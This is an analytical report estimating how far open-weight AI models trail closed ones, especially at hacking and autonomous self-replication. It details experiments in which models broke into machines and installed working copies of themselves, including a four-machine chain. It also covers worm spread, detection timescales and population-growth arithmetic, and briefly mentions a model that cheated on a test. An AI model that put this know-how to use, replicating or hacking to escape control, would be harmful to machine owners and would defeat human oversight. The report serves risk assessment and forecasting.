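Public questions can leak into training data, and developers can train a model on tasks very like those in a well-known test. Both raise the model's score more than its ability. Epoch AI acknowledges in its notes on the ECI that there is some evidence open-weight developers do this more than closed developers. If so, public benchmarks make the lag look shorter than it is. In September 2026, Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a test it had built from photographs of furniture assembly, which few developers are likely to have trained for.

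Private tests also have problems, most of which make the lag look longer. Researchers who want to keep their questions secret can't send them to just any company, so they often run open-weight models on outside hosts that promise not to keep data. Those hosts sometimes introduce subtle faults that lower a model's scores. But faulty hosting can't explain CAISI's result, because CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud hardware itself and first checked that it could reproduce the developer's GPQA-Diamond score.

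Some of the private tests are not fully private either. OpenAI has had access to questions from FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and testing a closed model on ARC-AGI means sending the questions through its developer's service. Any advantage from this would go to closed models and again make the lag look longer.

Chance also affects the measured lag. Scores vary a little from run to run, so the first model to reach a level has often scored higher than it usually would. Testers usually run more closed models than open-weight ones, which gives closed models more chances to reach a level early by luck and makes the lag look longer than it is. Missing tests can also distort the lag, which looks too long if nobody has tested the first open-weight model to reach the level and too short if nobody has tested the first closed one.

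The largest omission is the closed models that developers have not released. Cloutier and colleagues report that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, and they estimate the delay for Anthropic's Mythos at 114 days or less. Open-weight models would be months further behind if the lag were measured against what the companies had privately. This doesn't affect a forecast that uses public models throughout, but if a forecaster dates the crossing from a company's internal model and then adds a lag measured from public releases, the predicted date will be too early by the length of the release delay.

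Researchers also have to decide when an open-weight model counts as released. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 but planned to publish the weights on 27 July, according to the AI newsletter Interconnects. Raschka counts from the day the weights are public. That is the right date for replication because nobody outside the company can run a copy before then.

Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects that a single number hides which abilities the models have. This would be true even if general ability could be measured perfectly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 88.3 on a test of work in a computer terminal, half a point below the closed model it was compared with, but was 92 Elo points behind Claude Fable 5 on professional knowledge work. A gap of that size means that judges comparing the two would choose Fable's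 work about 63% of the time. Cloutier and colleagues prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, although Kimi K3 may score higher on their own tests.

The lag on private tests is probably the better guide for replication. Developers compete over scores on public benchmarks but have little reason to train models to copy themselves, so open-weight models' replication skills are unlikely to benefit from similar training. Poor hosting and lucky first scores may have somewhat inflated the private-test lag of eight to ten months, so six to ten months is a reasonable range for general ability. The six-to-seven-month lag in hacking is at the low end of that range.

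### The lag looking back and the wait ahead

All these figures are backward-looking lags. The forward-looking lag is the same only if open-weight models improve as fast as closed ones have.

Suppose the score gap is *G* points, closed models have been gaining *a* points a year, and open-weight models will gain *b* points a year. The backward-looking lag is the time since closed models were at today's open-weight level, which is *G/a* years. The forward-looking lag is the time open-weight models will take to reach today's closed level, which is *G/b* years. The two lags differ if open-weight models will improve at a different rate than closed models have.

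Scores in Epoch AI's table give a rough idea of the difference. Between the release of R1 on 20 January 2025 and that of Kimi K2.6 fifteen months later, the best closed score rose from 142.8 to 157.7 and the best open-weight score from 139.9 to 151.6, or about 12 and 9 points a year. At those rates, the 6.1-point gap on 20 April 2026 would mean a backward-looking lag of about six months and a forward-looking lag of about eight. The comparison starts when open-weight models were unusually close to closed ones, so it may understate their usual pace.

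Sudden advances make the two lags differ much more. When OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, the backward-looking lag didn't change that day, because open-weight models still matched the same older closed models. But the time they would need to catch up became much longer, at least for reasoning tasks. Catching up took 4.3 months on some benchmarks and 8.5 months on the set that Cloutier and colleagues used. A backward-looking lag of three months can therefore be correct on the day closed models gain an ability that open-weight models will take another eight months to match.

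The opposite can happen just before a strong open-weight release, when the backward-looking lag is at its longest but the remaining wait may be only days. Mozilla says the gap "resets every release cycle", and a forecaster who measures it at only one point in the cycle may mistake an effect of release timing for a trend.

Leaving out levels that open-weight models haven't reached yet also makes the average lag look too short, because it removes many of the longest lags. Suppose closed models passed ten levels in the past year. Open-weight models have matched six of them, after four months on average, and the other four have gone unmatched for nine months. Even if open-weight models matched those four tomorrow, the average lag across all ten would be six months, and it would be higher if they took longer.

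The May 2026 analysis partly addresses this by dating each lag to the open-weight model that ended it. Its figure for May 2026 covers the lags that were ending then, so it can fairly be compared with figures for earlier years. But the average leaves out any ability that open-weight models still lack, however long ago closed models gained it. The full lag enters the data only when an open-weight model catches up.

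Medical researchers face the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive. They keep those patients in the data and record that each survived at least until the end of the study. Forecasters can do the same for a capability level that open-weight models haven't matched, by recording a lag of at least the time since closed models reached it. If closed models pass a replication test and open-weight models still fail it ten months later, the lag for that test is at least ten months, even if the average lag on general benchmarks is four months.

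## How far behind are they at hacking and long tasks?

A general index averages skills that matter for replication with many that don't. A system trying to replicate has to work through a long series of steps without help, and on some routes it has to break into machines, but it has little use for graduate-level chemistry. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 91% on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, level with the closed model Claude Opus 4.8. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits (programs that attack through a flaw in other software), GLM-5.2 scored 21%, Opus 4.8 scored 38% and Claude Mythos Preview scored 57%.

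Long tasks magnify small differences in skill. If the steps are independent, a model that gets each one right 98% of the time will finish a 32-step task about 52% of the time, while a model at 95% per step will finish it about 19% of the time. This larger score gap doesn't necessarily mean a longer lag, because closed models would also have finished about 19% of these tasks when they were at 95% per step. The lag grows with task length only if open-weight models do worse on long tasks than the older closed models that match them on short ones. The best way to find out is to test the same models on both short and long tasks.

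### Short tasks and a long one

AISI's July 2026 study *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* did this with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The short tests were 70 narrow tasks, each on one skill, such as cryptography or finding flaws in websites. AISI sorted them into four difficulty levels. The easiest 18 needed a technical background but little security knowledge, and the hardest 8 needed an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task.

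GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models from four months earlier. This was true at all four levels, so GLM-5.2 didn't fall further behind when tasks required more expertise. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind, matching Claude Opus 4.5. AISI also ran the models on its full set of 96 tasks with 20 times as many tokens, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed ones.

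The long test was a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines and a 32-step path through them. AISI estimates that an expert would need roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. It got as far as Opus 4.5, which came out just under seven months before GLM-5.2.

DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best closed models at hacking even when it was new. V4-Pro therefore lagged by at least seven months there, and probably more, although AISI's headline range for the two models is four to seven months.

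Both open-weight models were further behind on the long simulated-network test than on the short, narrow tasks, but AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than narrow tasks. It also can't tell why a model stalls. GLM-5.2 may have lacked the hacking skill for one particular step, or it may have been unable to keep a long plan going. Only the second would mean the task's length was the problem.

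The measurement is also coarse, because lags are counted from the release dates of closed models. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 are consecutive versions, released in November and February, so GLM-5.2's lags of seven and four months differ by only one model release.

In internal tests, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The 2026 lags are shorter on the narrow tasks but not on the network. All the 2026 lags may be slightly overestimated, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models.

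The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On the narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosts, so actual costs may differ.

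The $85 that pays for one Opus run would therefore pay for about 70 runs of DeepSeek V4-Pro. Cheap retries can make up for low reliability when a model succeeds occasionally, but they don't help with a step it can never do.

### After the jumps of April 2026

AISI warned that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the most recent advances in closed models. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were catching up with models from before those jumps.

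Some evidence on the newer level came within weeks, when UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on the same network just before the planned release of its weights on 27 July. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed all 32 steps in one of its ten runs.

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the network. GPT-5.5 was the second, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Both date from April, so an open-weight model first completed the network three to four months after a closed one. This gap is shorter than either of GLM-5.2's lags in AISI's study. But the open-weight model succeeded in only one of ten runs, which could be partly luck, and by then the two most reliable closed models completed the network in six and seven of their ten runs.

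Kimi K3 was weaker at writing exploits. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, and in all 41 tasks it failed to achieve arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The best closed models achieved it in 20 tasks on average. ExploitBench has no estimate of how long its tasks would take a person, so this weakness can't be attributed to their length.

It is also unclear how well either test's results apply to real networks. The Last Ones was deliberately built with a path for the attacker. It has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, and the model starts with access to the network. UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems when someone directs it to.

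Open-weight models were improving quickly at developing exploits, the skill Kimi K3 had lacked. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August, was more than twice as good at it as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned unreleased Firefox security fixes into working exploits for six versions of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

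Estimates of GLM-5.3's lag differ. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the Epoch AI analysis behind the six-to-seven-month figure for hacking, compares GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models on the Cyber ECI, a version of Epoch AI's index for hacking skills. The US government estimates a lag of only about four months, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

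The American estimate of a four-month lag implies that an open-weight model has roughly caught up with the April jumps, since Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared four months before GLM-5.3's release. Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months implies that none had done so by August. A lag that long puts open-weight models level with the best closed models of January or February, which GLM-5.2 had already matched on AISI's narrow tasks.

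Anthropic's tests support the shorter lag. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes both GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview as able to build complete exploits on their own. AsiaOne reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts in Anthropic's tests, against 14% for Mythos. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had restricted access to Mythos because of the danger of misuse, so it has an interest in showing that a freely available rival is dangerous. But the comparison also works against Anthropic commercially, because it makes the company's best hacking model look only slightly better than a free one.

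The testing company Irregular found a longer lag on multi-stage attacks. In its *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GLM-5.2 completed none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, a set of simulated attacks with many dependent stages. It often completed the early stages but couldn't complete the later ones. Irregular still put its overall hacking ability in a similar range to GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, with lower reliability.

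*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Closed models began to make similar progress with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3 came out. If GPT-5.2 completed fewer than three scenarios, the lag in reaching three could be shorter than eight months. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since completed nine of ten scenarios in a similar but not identical test.

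### Is hacking a special weakness?

Epoch AI's figures suggest that open-weight models are further behind at hacking than in general ability, where they lag by four months on average. CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2. It judged the model's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, from four months earlier, and its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from six months earlier.

CAISI's hacking index uses almost the same S-shaped curve as the ECI, but the steepness is the same for every test. A difference of 400 points corresponds to a tenfold change in the odds of success, so if one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points above it should solve the task 91% of the time.

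The disagreement probably comes from the choice of tests. CAISI's general index includes PortBench, the unpublished programming test on which Chinese models do poorly, so it shows a longer general lag than an index of mostly public benchmarks. Its hacking tests are also fairly short. Models had 300 messages to write each exploit in ExploitBench and about a million tokens for each puzzle in another test. AISI allowed 100 million tokens for a run on its network, although the two organisations count tokens differently. If open-weight models are weaker on long attacks, CAISI's hacking index would show little of that weakness.

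Z.ai's claims about GLM-5.2 are more favourable than the independent results. Z.ai placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability. CAISI measured 42% for GLM-5.2 and 61% for Opus 4.8 on PortBench. It also found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker on that benchmark than Opus 4.6, which is older than both models in Z.ai's comparison. Z.ai published no scores on hacking benchmarks for GLM-5.2.

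It did publish some for GLM-5.3. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports scores that put the model ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding flaws but well behind it at exploiting them. The exploitation result is consistent with a lag of some months. The flaw-finding result needs more caution, because a model may have memorized the code it is supposed to be examining. Irregular planted flaws in open-source software and found that code GLM-5.3 had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular reviewed. Closed models also reconstruct code from memory, so it is unclear how much this distorts the comparison. But a replicating agent would often encounter unfamiliar software, where memorized code would be less useful.

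### Time horizons

METR's time horizons measure the length of tasks directly and mostly concern software work, so they are closer to what a replicating agent does when it isn't hacking. METR put the time horizon of Kimi K2 Thinking at about an hour. Moonshot released the model on 6 November 2025, and CAISI found it was the most capable Chinese model at the time. The best closed models had reached about an hour by March 2025, so the lag was about eight months. Epoch AI's general index showed an average lag of only three months for the period ending just before that release.

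Closed models have since advanced a long way. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), METR reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks. It found time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

If time horizons double every 3.6 months and open-weight models lag by *L* months, the closed frontier's time horizon is 2^(*L*/3.6) times as long as that of the best open-weight model. It is about twice as long for a lag of four months, almost four times as long for seven and nearly five times as long for eight. With closed models at 27 hours, a lag of four to eight months would put the best open-weight model at roughly 6 to 12 hours.

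That range is an inference from other tests. AISI, CAISI and Irregular report how many tasks or steps GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 completed, and those counts can't be converted into time horizons on METR's tasks. The estimate for Kimi K2 Thinking is more than a year old, long enough for time horizons to double more than three times at METR's current rate. The hacking tests all predate Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight model that led Raschka's comparison in December.

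### Does the lag grow with the length of the task?

If the time horizons of open-weight and closed models double at the same rate, the lag is the same for tasks of any length. The lag grows with task length only if open-weight horizons double more slowly. Suppose closed models' horizons double every 3.6 months and open-weight models' every 4.6. Each doubling of task length then adds one month to the lag, so the lag is four months longer for a 16-hour task than for a one-hour task. Estimating the open-weight doubling time would require METR measurements of several recent open-weight models. Without them, the best evidence comes from comparing each model's lag on shorter and longer hacking tests.

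| Open-weight model | Lag on shorter tasks or a broad hacking index | Lag on long attacks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months | At least 7 months on the 32-step network |
| GLM-5.2 | 4 months | Just under 7 months on the network; at least 6 on Irregular's scenarios, which it never completed |
| Kimi K3 | No estimate in months | 3–4 months to a first completion of the network |
| GLM-5.3 | 4 months (CAISI) or 6–7 (Epoch AI) | About 8 months to a first completion of one of Irregular's scenarios |

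The three models with both kinds of result were all further behind on the long attacks, usually by two or three months. This probably isn't due to chance, because Irregular and AISI found the same weakness with different tests. Both also saw GLM-5.2 do well in the early stages of an attack and then fail to finish it.

Kimi K3 is the main evidence against the idea that open-weight models have a serious general weakness at long tasks, because it completed a 20-hour network soon after the first closed model did. Its completion rate was low, though, so open-weight models may still have a smaller weakness. Kimi K3 didn't meet METR's standard of success in half of attempts on the network, while at least two closed models did.

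There is therefore weak to moderate support for the idea that the lag grows with task length. The evidence comes from four models and two groups of testers, and all of it concerns hacking. AISI cautions against applying its results to other abilities, and the one time-horizon comparison for software work covers only tasks of about an hour. If replication depends on a long attack, six to eight months is a better estimate of the lag than the four months from CAISI's hacking index. If an agent rents its servers and doesn't need to hack anything, longer tasks may still increase the lag, but it isn't yet known by how much.

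## What have open-weight models done in replication experiments?

Open-weight models have made working copies of themselves in laboratory tests since late 2024, but the early tests gave the models access to everything they needed. In May 2026, researchers gave open-weight and closed models the same task of breaking into a machine and copying a model onto it. An open-weight model did at least as well as a closed model released about half a year before it, but much worse than one released three months before it.

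### Copying with access already granted

The first results came from Fudan University in Shanghai. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested agents built on two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. A trial succeeded if the agent, without human help, started a second agent that had the same functions, kept running and didn't depend on the first. Both the model and its scaffold had to be running, so copying the files wasn't enough. Qwen succeeded in nine of ten trials and Llama in five.

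The agents only had to replicate "on the local device", so they didn't need to break into anything or send files anywhere. Their weights and scaffold were in the folder where they started, and the machine had enough GPUs to run two copies. The work could still take more than 30 steps. Neither model ever refused, but some trials failed. In one, the agent suspected a conflict between programs and shut down its own model. In some of Llama's failures, the agent didn't realise that the copy needed a running model of its own.

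*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) followed up with a harder task and tested 32 models. The agent had to log in to a service that would give it a second virtual machine, move its files there, install whatever was missing and start the copy. The instructions included the login details, so the experiment did not test whether the agent could gain access on its own. Larger models had two hours and smaller ones had 40 minutes. A tester then greeted the copy to see whether it answered.

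Eleven of the 32 models succeeded at least once in ten trials. The best, Mistral Large and Qwen2.5 32B, each succeeded seven times, and Qwen2.5 14B, which can run on a mid-range personal computer, succeeded three times. Models that scored higher on LiveBench, a general benchmark, tended to replicate more often (correlation 0.69), and none scoring below about 39 replicated.

Ten trials are too few to measure a success rate precisely. Seven successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 40% to 90%. A model with a true rate of 20% would fail all ten trials about 11% of the time, so a few of the 21 models that never succeeded may have been capable of replicating.

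Open-weight models met this easy standard in June 2024, when the earliest of the successful models came out. In December 2024, OpenAI reported that its closed model o1 could complete few of the key steps in the company's own replication tests. o1 was much the stronger model on most benchmarks, so it is hard to believe that open-weight models were at least six months ahead, as the two dates would imply. Pan and colleagues suspect that the companies' tests failed to bring out what their models could do. The tasks were also different, and OpenAI's involved a Bitcoin wallet. The Fudan team didn't test closed models, because a copy of one would still have depended on the company's servers. Its results therefore can't be used to measure the lag, which requires giving both kinds of model the same test.

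### Breaking in first

Palisade's experiment had such a test and added the step that the Fudan studies left out. Air and colleagues placed each agent on one machine and gave it the address of another, which ran a web application they had deliberately made vulnerable. They tracked each run through eight milestones. The first four covered finding the application and gaining full control of the target, and the last four were finding the model's files, transferring them, starting the model and getting it to answer a request. A run counted as a success only if it reached the eighth milestone.

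The team did more than 1,000 runs with four open-weight and six closed models, varying how the prompt described the task and how much information it gave the agent about what to copy. The table gives the results for the first target, excluding runs in which the model refused. The closed agents installed Qwen3.5-122B in place of their own model.

| Model | Type | Released | Took full control of the target | Produced a working copy |
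|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Closed | May 2025 | 100% | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| GPT-5 | Closed | August 2025 | 96% | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | November 2025 | 100% | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| GPT-5.1 | Closed | November 2025 | 91% | 0 of 85 (0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | February 2026 | 97% | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | March 2026 | 94% | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Open-weight | By May 2026 | 36% | 0 of 25 (0%) |
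| Qwen3.5-122B | Open-weight | By May 2026 | 64% | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Open-weight | By May 2026 | 81% | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open-weight | By May 2026 | 58% | 16 of 48 (33%) |

Every closed model, including the oldest, broke into this target easily. The improvement between Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 was in copying the weights. Opus 4 took control of the target in all 36 runs but transferred the weights in only 8. Opus 4.5 transferred them in 32 of 37 runs but then usually failed to get the model to answer. Opus 4.6 transferred them in 35 of 36 runs and got an answer in 29.

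The open-weight models had more trouble breaking in. Qwen3.6-27B took control in only 28 of its 48 runs, but 16 of those 28 produced a working copy. The Qwen models were also improving quickly. Qwen3.5-35B never produced a working copy, while its successor of the same size did so in 13% of runs.

To test whether the copies could also replicate, Air and colleagues saved a successful copy of Qwen3.5-122B and ran it many times against a second target, then did the same with a copy of that copy. The success rate was 9% at the second step and 6% at the third. At those rates, about one in a thousand attempts would get through all three steps in a row (0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06).

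The smaller Qwen3.6-27B completed an unbroken chain. The researchers rented four machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave the agent on the first one a single prompt. Without further human help, the agent broke into the second machine and installed a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the next copy did the same to the fourth. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then stopped it, although the last copy was working and could have continued. They report only one such chain, which is too few to estimate how often an attempt would succeed. If the model had a 33% chance of success at each of the three steps, it would complete about one chain in 27.

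Palisade also built a simulator of how such agents might spread. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that it gave 13,000 copies in twelve hours for Opus, assuming that targets never run out. The measured 81% success rate implies roughly the same number if each copy attacks one new machine every 45 minutes, since twelve hours allow 16 rounds and 1.81¹⁶ is about 13,000. Palisade calls the figure an upper limit, but it applies to Opus copying itself, which didn't happen in the experiment. Opus 4.6 installed copies of Qwen3.5-122B, which would have continued at something closer to Qwen's 19% success rate. At 19% per round, the same calculation gives about 16 copies.

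In another 2026 experiment, a worm that Guan and colleagues built around a small open-weight model spread to an average of 62% of the machines on an isolated test network within a week.

### The lag that Palisade's results imply

The threshold method used for benchmarks can also measure the lag in replication. Opus 4.5 reached a 16% success rate in November 2025, and Qwen3.6-27B had passed that rate by the time Palisade published its results on 7 May 2026. The lag at that level was at most about five and a half months. It may have been shorter, because it should be measured to the date Qwen's weights became public.

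In February 2026, Opus 4.6 became the first closed model in the experiment to reach 33%. The open-weight Qwen3.6-27B reached it by May, so the lag at that level was at most three months. No open-weight model had come close to Opus 4.6's 81%, so the lag at that level was at least three months and still growing.

These figures come from far fewer runs than the size of the study suggests. The comparison between Qwen3.6-27B and Opus 4.5 uses 85 runs, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap, at 22% to 47% for Qwen and 8% to 31% for Opus 4.5. If the models were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large in somewhat under one comparison in ten. It is safer to treat them as level, which still implies a lag of half a year. Qwen was clearly better than Opus 4, from May 2025, so the lag was less than a year even if Qwen was really a little behind Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 outperformed Qwen by too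 much to attribute to chance, since its interval starts at 65%.

The closed and open-weight models also ran in different setups. The closed models used a simple custom scaffold in which one agent did everything. The Qwen models ran in ready-made coding tools, and the agent that broke in had to hand the copying over to a second agent, which could start with an empty working memory. Air and colleagues chose this because the open-weight models tended to run out of working memory during the task. The handover probably helped Qwen3.6-27B, which almost always managed it, but it may have hurt Qwen3.5-122B, which took control of the target 30 times and started the second agent in only 15 of those runs.

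A larger advantage for Qwen3.6-27B was that it had less to copy. It installed its own weights, while the closed models had to install a model with more than four times as many parameters and about 119 gigabytes of files. The older closed models failed at the copying step. The Qwen agents could also imitate a working installation of the model on their own machine, whereas the closed models had only the stored files.

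Qwen3.5-122B and the closed models all installed the same model, so file size doesn't affect the comparison between them. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of runs and Opus 4.5 in 16%, which is practically a tie. The lag of at most half a year therefore doesn't depend on the smaller model's advantage in file size, but the lag of three months at the 33% level does.

Counting refusals as failures lowers Qwen3.6-27B's success rate from 33% to 27% and Opus 4.5's from 16% to 14%. Qwen3.5-122B's rate falls much further, from 19% to 7%, because it refused 77 of 124 requests. Leaving refusals out is the right choice for measuring capability, since anyone with the weights can train a model not to refuse. But how often a model refused depended partly on how the prompt described the task, so the remaining runs don't cover the prompts evenly. Some prompts may also have been easier to follow, which would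 skew the success rates, especially Qwen3.5-122B's.

The results for breaking in suggest a longer lag. Opus 4 took control of the first target in every run, and a year later the best Qwen model did so in 81% of runs. On this step alone, open-weight models were at least eleven months behind. The gap may be due more to the target than to the models, because Qwen3.5-122B took control in 94% and 96% of its runs at the second and third steps of the chain. The closed models didn't attempt those targets, so the two groups can't be compared on them.

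An open-weight model may have matched Opus 4.6 since May. The best candidate is GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, which CAISI found to be about as good at hacking. If it is also as good at replication, the lag at that level was four months. GLM-5.2 came out too late for Palisade's experiment, but Zhou and Freeman included it in their October test at Anthropic, which used eight cloud machines that imitated small Android devices. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model to complete the copying process, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials.

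That test was easier than Palisade's in two ways. The imitation devices didn't require a login, and GLM-5.2 directed the copying from a separate server because the devices were too small to run it. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiments had shown neither self-replication nor hacking. His objection is fair if replication means that the model doing the work also copies itself, since GLM-5.2 never ran on the machines it reached. Zhou and Freeman describe their tests as simplified. They also found that models of 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. Qwen3.6-27B had done better in Palisade's test, on the large servers people normally use for such models, so a model's success in one environment may not carry over to another.

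A reasonable estimate from these results is that open-weight models lag by three to six months on an easy version of replication. The upper half of that range deserves more weight because the shortest figure comes from the comparison in which Qwen had the most help. Open-weight models lag by six to eight months on long simulated attacks, and the lag would probably be closer to that if replication required getting through a well-maintained network.

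### Which models can write a replicator?

An AI system could also reproduce by writing a program that trains its offspring, which requires a different skill. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) studied programs that train a tiny language model to reproduce the program's own text. When someone runs that text, it trains another tiny model, and the cycle repeats. Hintze investigated whether such systems can evolve and also tested which existing models could write such a program.

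Each model received a description of the environment where its program would run. It then had up to five rounds to write the program, with an error report after each failure. To succeed, it had to produce a replicator whose offspring could reproduce too.

Hintze tried nine flagship models, and five succeeded, including DeepSeek's. Of the other four, two failed, one was unavailable, and the provider's filter blocked the request to Claude Opus 5.5. Among seven open-weight models of 14 to 32 billion parameters, only Qwen3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B succeeded. None of the 18 models that Hintze ran locally succeeded, although some had up to 30 billion parameters. Hintze had compressed the local models to save memory, which may have reduced their ability.

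Most models were tested in only one conversation, so one failure doesn't prove much. Qwen3.8 27B failed where Qwen3.6 27B, an older model of the same size, had succeeded. The results can't be used to estimate the lag, because the closed models were all recent and nobody knows which earlier one would have been the first to pass. They do fit with Palisade's results in that Qwen3.6 27B is among the smallest models to succeed at either task, though a 14-billion-parameter model succeeded when the Fudan researchers supplied the access.

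These replicators are far from what forecasters have in mind. The simplest has about 1.2 million parameters and encodes nothing except its own program. Hintze also tried to pass on the abilities of a real model, Qwen3-0.6B, by training a new model on its output. After about two days on a data-centre GPU, the new model had about a third of the original's advantage over guessing on standard benchmarks. Copying a weight file takes much less computation and loses nothing, so a system trying to produce capable offspring would have little reason to train them from scratch. Hintze concludes that replication by teaching is not yet practical for large models.

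### Finding machines, surviving and paying

In all these experiments, the researchers provided machines for the agent to copy itself to, and Palisade made sure that its targets had suitable GPUs. Even in the chain across three continents, the researchers had set up each machine in advance so that the agent could find the next one. Outside an experiment, an agent would have to find powerful machines that were both reachable and badly protected. Air and colleagues expect this to be the main obstacle, since few servers on the public internet have the right hardware.

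The targets also had nobody defending them. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and said the outcome might be much less frightening in a company with even moderate monitoring. Other security experts argued in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored network would look suspicious.

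Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine wherever people run AI models. They also cite a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant, in which organisations took a median of ten days to detect an intrusion, while one of Palisade's agents needs 30 to 60 minutes to make a copy. But the ten-day median covers all kinds of intrusion, many of which use little of the victim's hardware. The owner of an expensive GPU server would probably notice sooner, because the server would become slow or unavailable.

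None of the agents had to pay for anything, so the tests leave out obtaining resources, the first part of the UK AI Security Institute's breakdown. An agent that takes over other people's machines doesn't have to pay for them, but it loses each machine when its owner discovers the agent, so it has to keep finding replacements.

Whether a population of copies grows depends on whether the average copy makes more than one successor before someone removes it. If targets were always available, a 33% success rate and 45 minutes per attempt would let Qwen3.6-27B make a new copy about every two and a quarter hours, so the population would grow if copies lasted longer than that on average. If finding a suitable machine took three weeks and owners removed each copy after ten days, the population would die out even if every attempt succeeded. The experiments measured the success rate on easy targets,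 but not the search time or how long a copy lasts, for either open-weight or closed models.

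## Does the hardware they need add a second delay?

Anyone can download an open-weight model, but running it takes a machine with enough memory to hold it. A gaming PC can run a small model, while the largest ones need a server that rents for tens of thousands of dollars a month. Hardware can therefore delay replication even after a capable open-weight model is available, and how long depends on the kind of machine the forecaster assumes.

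### How much memory a model needs

A model runs quickly only if its weights sit in fast memory, usually that of the GPUs themselves. The space they take up depends on the number of parameters and on the numerical precision, which is the number of bits that store each one:

memory for the weights (gigabytes) = parameters (billions) × bits per parameter ÷ 8

At 16 bits, a common precision for published weights, a 27-billion-parameter model takes 27 × 16 ÷ 8 = 54 GB. Rounding each parameter to 4 bits cuts that to about a quarter and usually makes the model slightly less capable. 4-bit formats also store some scaling numbers, so Epoch AI allows 0.54 bytes per parameter instead of 0.5.

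| Model | Parameters | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 54 GB | 27 GB | 15 GB |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 122 billion | 244 GB | 122 GB | 66 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,512 GB |

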